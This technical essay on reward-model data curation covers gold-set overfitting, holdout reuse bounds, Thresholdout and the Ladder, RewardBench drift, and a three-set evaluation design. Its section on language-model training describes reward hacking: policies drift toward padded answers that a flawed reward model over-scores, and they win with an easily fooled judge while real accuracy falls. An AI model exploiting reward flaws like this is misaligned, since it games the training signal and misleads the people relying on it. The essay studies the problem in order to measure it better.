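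The saving also depends on how reliably the developer can recognise a mistake before paying for a label. Lightman and colleagues could check every final answer. RLTHF has a machine label for each pair and a reward model whose preference may differ from that label. A developer using a gold set knows the model's errors only on the gold pairs, and has to assume that the model is wrong on their neighbours for the same reason. With the error rates of 35% and 20% assumed earlier, this method finds 1.75 times as many errors per label as random selection, a much smaller advantage than a perfect check would give.

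Label noise can cancel even that advantage. Suppose annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time on a clear pair but only 60% of the time on a close one. A label conveys 1 − H(q) bits about which answer is better, where q is the chance that the label is right and H is the function used earlier to score disagreement between models. That is 0.53 bits for the clear pair and 0.03 for the close one, so it takes about 18 labels on close pairs to get as much information as one label on a clear pair gives. If the model already ranks the clear pair correctly with high confidence, neither label will improve it much, so the best pairs to label are those on which people are sure and the model is wrong.

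This helps explain why InfoMax did poorly and why RLTHF, with most of the noise removed from its labels, did well. Zhao and Jun's rule is a partial counterexample, because it selects pairs whose ranking is uncertain and still did better than the others on Anthropic's data. But they trained only the final layer of a reward model, which makes uncertainty much easier to estimate than in a full network.

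Results also depend on whether the labels train a language model or a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, always pairing an answer from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model gave the best results for language models and by far the worst for reward models. A success or failure with one kind of model is therefore weak evidence about the other, including the null result from Oh and colleagues.

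Measuring only overall accuracy can hide a real saving in labels. Suppose a failure region makes up 5% of requests, and 1,000 targeted labels raise accuracy there from 65% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.75 points, which a comparison with three seeds would probably not detect. Yet random selection would need about 20,000 labels to get 1,000 from the region. A developer running the matched test should therefore measure accuracy both inside and outside the targeted regions, using separate test pairs for each. Accuracy outside matters because using 1,000 labels on one region leaves fewer for all other requests.

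## Overfitting to the gold set

Each round of the labelling loop adds training data chosen to correct the reward model's errors on the gold set. A higher gold score after several rounds is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a higher score on pairs not used in the loop. Three problems can make the gold score misleading.

Reusing the gold set many times can inflate the accuracy measured on it. Suppose a developer tests 100 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The best one will score about 82% on 2,000 gold pairs and about 86% on 300, just by chance. Checkpoints from a single training run share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

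An improvement may also be real but limited to the kinds of examples in the gold set. Min and colleagues' reward model improved on a trusted set in which the shorter answer was always preferred, but got worse on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

The loop can also copy wrong gold labels into the training data. Suppose 100 of 2,000 gold labels are wrong, and a reward model with a true accuracy of 95% makes its errors independently of them. Its measured accuracy is 90.5%. If training on the copied labels then makes the model match 60 more of the wrong gold labels, its measured accuracy rises to 93.5% while its true accuracy falls to 92%.

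### Where the gold pairs enter Skywork's loop

Skywork's pipeline uses the gold set in four ways.

| Use | What passes from the gold set into the loop |
|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | Which checkpoint gets the most gold pairs right |
| Retrieving new pairs | The model's result on every single gold pair |
| Worked examples for the labelling models | The gold pairs themselves, with their human labels |
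| Training the gold reward model | All the human labels |

By the time Liu and colleagues test a checkpoint on the gold set, that set has already influenced which silver pairs the model trained on and what labels they got. The gold set is held out only in the sense that the reward model in the loop doesn't train on it directly. The models whose benchmark scores they track through the eight iterations do train on it, together with the silver pairs.

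The gold set grows in every iteration, which reduces the weight of the older pairs. But the new gold pairs come from the retrieved neighbours, so they mostly resemble requests already in the set. Adding them also makes scores from different iterations hard to compare. If a model is right on 80% of 1,000 gold pairs and the team adds 500 harder ones on which it is right 65% of the time, its gold accuracy drops to 75% although the model hasn't changed.

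The separate set of human labels that Liu and colleagues use as a sanity check is better suited to detecting overfitting, because they don't base any decisions on it. But they don't report its size, source or scores. Reporting the accuracy on both sets after each iteration, sixteen numbers in all, would show whether accuracy rose faster on the gold set. They later report agreement with people on an internal held-out benchmark, but don't say whether it is the same set.

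### Why adaptive choices weaken the guarantee

A standard calculation limits how far luck can inflate the scores of models chosen in advance. If a developer fixes k models without looking at the n gold pairs, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give

P(any measured accuracy is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Hoeffding's inequality covers one model, and the union bound adds up the k chances of failure. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

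ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

For 100 checkpoints and 2,000 gold pairs, ε is about 4.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for a single model. ε grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

The calculation fails when earlier gold scores influence which model the developer tests next, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains. Suppose a developer tests 100 reward models on 2,000 gold pairs, and every model guesses at random. By luck, about half score slightly above 50% and the others slightly below. The developer reverses the verdicts of the low scorers and combines all 100 models by majority vote. The combined model's true accuracy is still 50%, but it scores about 57% on the gold set, an error well outside the 4.6-point limit.

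Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, though no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. Cross-validation would not have helped, because they would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and test the classifier.

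They also describe how to repair the bound by counting every model the developer could have ended up testing. Suppose a loop runs for eight rounds, tests ten checkpoints per round, and the only information it passes on from the gold set is which checkpoint won. There are ten possible checkpoints in the first round, 100 in the second and 10⁸ in the eighth, or about 111 million in total across all eight rounds. The table uses this total as k.

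| Gold pairs | One model | 100 models fixed in advance | Eight rounds of ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.8 points | 11.8 points | 19.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | 7.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |

Choosing checkpoints therefore does limited damage if the gold set is large. The same calculation gives no useful guarantee for retrieval, which depends on which individual pairs the model gets wrong. With 2,000 pairs there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of errors, so the calculation allows the gold score to be wrong by 59 points. The actual error may be far smaller, but this argument can no longer rule out one that large.

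### Reusable holdouts and the Ladder

One remedy is to let the developer see less of the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out set:

1. It compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two are close.
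3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out the held-out accuracy from many near misses. In the experiment with random data, it prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, in which 20 attributes were related to the label, it still let the researchers find a good classifier.

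The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but only if few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of "bad" hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of that size. The simpler version of the proof also requires about 55 million held-out examples to estimate the accuracy of 100 models within 5 points with 95% confidence, while allowing ten questions to reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiments and note that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

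Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't exploit small random fluctuations. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k for k submissions, while the Ladder's grows with the cube root of log k. But even with the best margin, the proven limit on the Ladder's error is about 26 points for 100 submissions and 2,000 examples.

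*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found the Ladder fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to a participant with many accounts. A company has the same problem if several teams tune their own reward models on one gold set and share their results.

Both methods work for choosing a checkpoint, which needs only a single score, but they can't protect a set that is used to guide retrieval or included in prompts, because those uses need the individual pairs and labels. Thresholdout also has a problem here because silver and gold labels differ in quality. A good reward model might agree with 80% of noisy silver labels and 88% of gold ones. That gap would use up the budget even without overfitting, unless the developer chose the one-sided version, which reacts only when the training score is higher.

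### Why image benchmarks held up better than feared

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes the usual advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of a project. In practice, researchers often use popular test sets for tens of thousands of evaluations. If reuse were as harmful as the worst case suggests, years of published progress on these test sets would be partly illusory.

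To test whether reusing a test set leads to overfitting, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. But newer models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, lost less than older ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern for the larger benchmark ImageNet. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on both test sets, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old test set.

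Evidence from the competition site Kaggle supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to one competition on judging photo quality and found that the public scores were mostly within the error expected from chance. They also mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores in other competitions.

These results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who uses a gold set only to choose checkpoints. Researchers working on the image benchmarks also mostly reacted to an overall score, and the models kept their ranking on new test sets. Choosing a checkpoint requires only that ranking. The absolute score is less reliable, since scores fell by a few points even on test sets meant to reproduce the original.

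This reassurance doesn't apply to retrieval, because nobody built ImageNet training sets by finding the nearest neighbours of each misclassified test image and labelling them with that image as an example. Nearest-neighbour search is also good at finding near-copies. If a model gets 75 of 300 gold pairs wrong and the pool contains near-copies of 30 of them, training on those copies could raise gold accuracy from 75% to 85% without making the model any better at similar questions.

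### What happened to RewardBench

RewardBench is a heavily used test for reward models, but gains on it from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably carry over to newer benchmarks. The table shows six of the models that Liu and colleagues compared. The last column gives each model's average score on the other five benchmarks they used.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of five others |
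|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (v0.2) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 56.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

Apart from InternLM2, the models rank in almost the same order on RewardBench 2 as on RewardBench. If developers had only been selecting models that got lucky on particular RewardBench questions, the new questions should have changed the order more. But QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which is near the top on both, comes last on the other five tests. Several parts of RewardBench 2 are new versions of parts of the original. In these examples, the problem looks more like improvement confined to what one family of tests measures than like repeated reuse of the same questions.

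The leaderboard also encouraged developers to build similar models. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 use the same base model or very similar training data.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. This drop is a poor measure of overfitting because the format also changed. In the original, a model ranks two answers, while in the new benchmark it mostly picks the best of four, so chance performance falls from 50% to 25%. If a model ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, it will pick the right answer out of four in 0.9³, or 73%, of cases, a 17-point drop without any overfitting. The questions are also harder, and most of the prompts are new.

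Liu and colleagues' advice on budgeting could also cause overfitting to the newer benchmarks. They suggest tracking the average benchmark score and stopping once another million curated pairs adds less than a threshold such as 0.3 points. Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition as a form of adaptive reuse. A developer who uses this stopping rule has tuned on the benchmarks and needs a different test for the final model. A threshold of 0.3 points is also small compared with the differences of up to 0.6 points that Liu and colleagues found between reward models trained on comparable subsets.

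### The human check of Stage 2

One worry about overfitting is that the Stage 2 filter could spread the gold reward model's biases to millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues address this with the human check of sampled pairs mentioned earlier, in which people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it flipped.

This is good evidence that the filter improves the labels overall. Suppose it keeps 65% of the pairs, the share of the 40 million that ended up in the curated collection. People would then have accepted about 59% of the original labels (0.65 × 86% + 0.35 × 8%), far fewer than after filtering. A filter that only imposed the gold reward model's quirks would not produce such a gain.

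The check is weaker evidence about mistakes that the annotators share. Liu and colleagues don't say who judged the samples. If the annotators who made the gold labels also judged the samples, following the same guidelines, they would tend to approve the same mistakes. The gold reward model's advantage over the company's earlier reward models could also come partly from learning these annotators' habits. Liu and colleagues also don't give sample sizes for the check.

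### How training a language model moves the inputs

The people in that check judged answers that were already in the pool. In use, a reward model scores answers from a language model that keeps changing in response to those scores, so even a gold set that was representative at first will gradually stop being representative.

The size of the shift follows from the training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift with strength τ. For each prompt x, the language model that maximises it gives an answer y a probability proportional to

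π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

Suppose the starting model's answers all deserve the same score, and the reward model scores them correctly except for the 1% that are padded with irrelevant detail, which it scores 2 points too high. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each padded answer relative to the others by e⁴, or about 55, so the padded share rises from 1% to 36%. A gold set of 300 pairs drawn from the starting model would contain about six padded answers among its 600, too few to reveal the problem.

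Recent experiments by Oh and colleagues show what this kind of shift can do. With the small, easily fooled judge, win rates were often above 90%, even for some language models whose accuracy on ordinary benchmarks had fallen sharply. With a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the judge, accuracy fell less. Oh and colleagues didn't have people check the judges' verdicts before and after training, so the results are indirect evidence that the reward models became less accurate.

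Liu and colleagues' own training runs show more clearly that a reward model with a high benchmark score can still make a language model worse. The company's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model scores 93.1 on RewardBench, but when they used it to train a Llama model, the Llama model's average over four chat benchmarks fell from 33.2 to 31.6. The same reward model raised a Qwen model's average from 40.0 to 45.9, so the effect can depend on which language model is trained.

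Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the language model come from different model families, and they recommend using the same family for both. That doesn't explain this case, since the reward model that harmed Llama is based on Llama. The new Skywork reward models improved both language models, but the team took the training prompts from its own pool of preference data. These runs therefore tested the reward models on new answers to familiar kinds of request.

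### A design with three sets

A developer can avoid much of the trouble by giving each job its own trusted pairs.

The error-finding set is for directing retrieval and supplying worked examples. Anyone on the project may read its pairs and results, but nobody should report accuracy on it as a measure of quality. The checkpoint set is only for deciding whether a new checkpoint should replace the current one, and the developer sees only total scores. A simple version of the Ladder would replace the current checkpoint only if the new one wins by a fixed margin, such as 2 points, or eight pairs out of 400. The audit set stays sealed until the loop ends. Kaggle separates the last two sets in the same way, with a public leaderboard during the competition and a private one for the final ranking.

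The developer can also use the audit set to distinguish the three problems if it includes two parts. The first should come from the same source as the other sets and have labels from the same annotators, plus a second set of labels from people who had no role in the loop. The second should come from recent use and include answers from the current language model. The table shows invented results for a reward model that started at 76% everywhere.

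| What happened | Checkpoint set | Audit, same source and annotators | Audit, recent use | Audit, same source, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 85% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Reuse inflated the score | 85% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Only covered requests improved | 85% | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| The loop copied labelling mistakes | 85% | 84% | 83% | 77% |

With 400 pairs in the checkpoint set and in each part of the audit, an 8-point gap between two sets has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Adding 300 pairs for finding errors brings the total to 1,500 pairs and 1,900 labels, because the new annotators relabel 400 pairs. New annotators may differ in taste, so the developer should compare their labels with the old ones before calling a disagreement a mistake.

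A developer with only 300 trusted pairs doesn't have enough for all these sets. A reasonable compromise is to use 200 for finding errors and set aside the other 100 for the final test. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points at 85% accuracy. The developer can then use held-out silver labels to choose the checkpoint, or decide in advance to use the last one.

The separation works only if near-copies don't cross it. The developer has to put all pairs with the same prompt into the same set and, before the first retrieval, remove close matches to the checkpoint and audit sets from the pool. When Liu and colleagues checked for overlap with public benchmarks by searching for 13 shared words, they found by manual inspection that about 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. Matching words also misses paraphrases and translations, so a second search by embedding is worth adding.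 Its similarity threshold should be set to remove reworded questions but keep other questions on the same topic. If whole topics were removed, the reward model would be tested on topics left out of its training, and the audit would underrate it.

The developer also has to replace the sealed set over time, because it is no longer an independent test once they have opened it and adjusted the loop in response. The old pairs can move to the error-finding set, and new pairs with answers from the latest language model can replace them. The developer should schedule these replacements in advance, for instance at every major retraining of the language model. Replacing the sealed set only after a disappointing result would give the reward model another chance to pass by luck.
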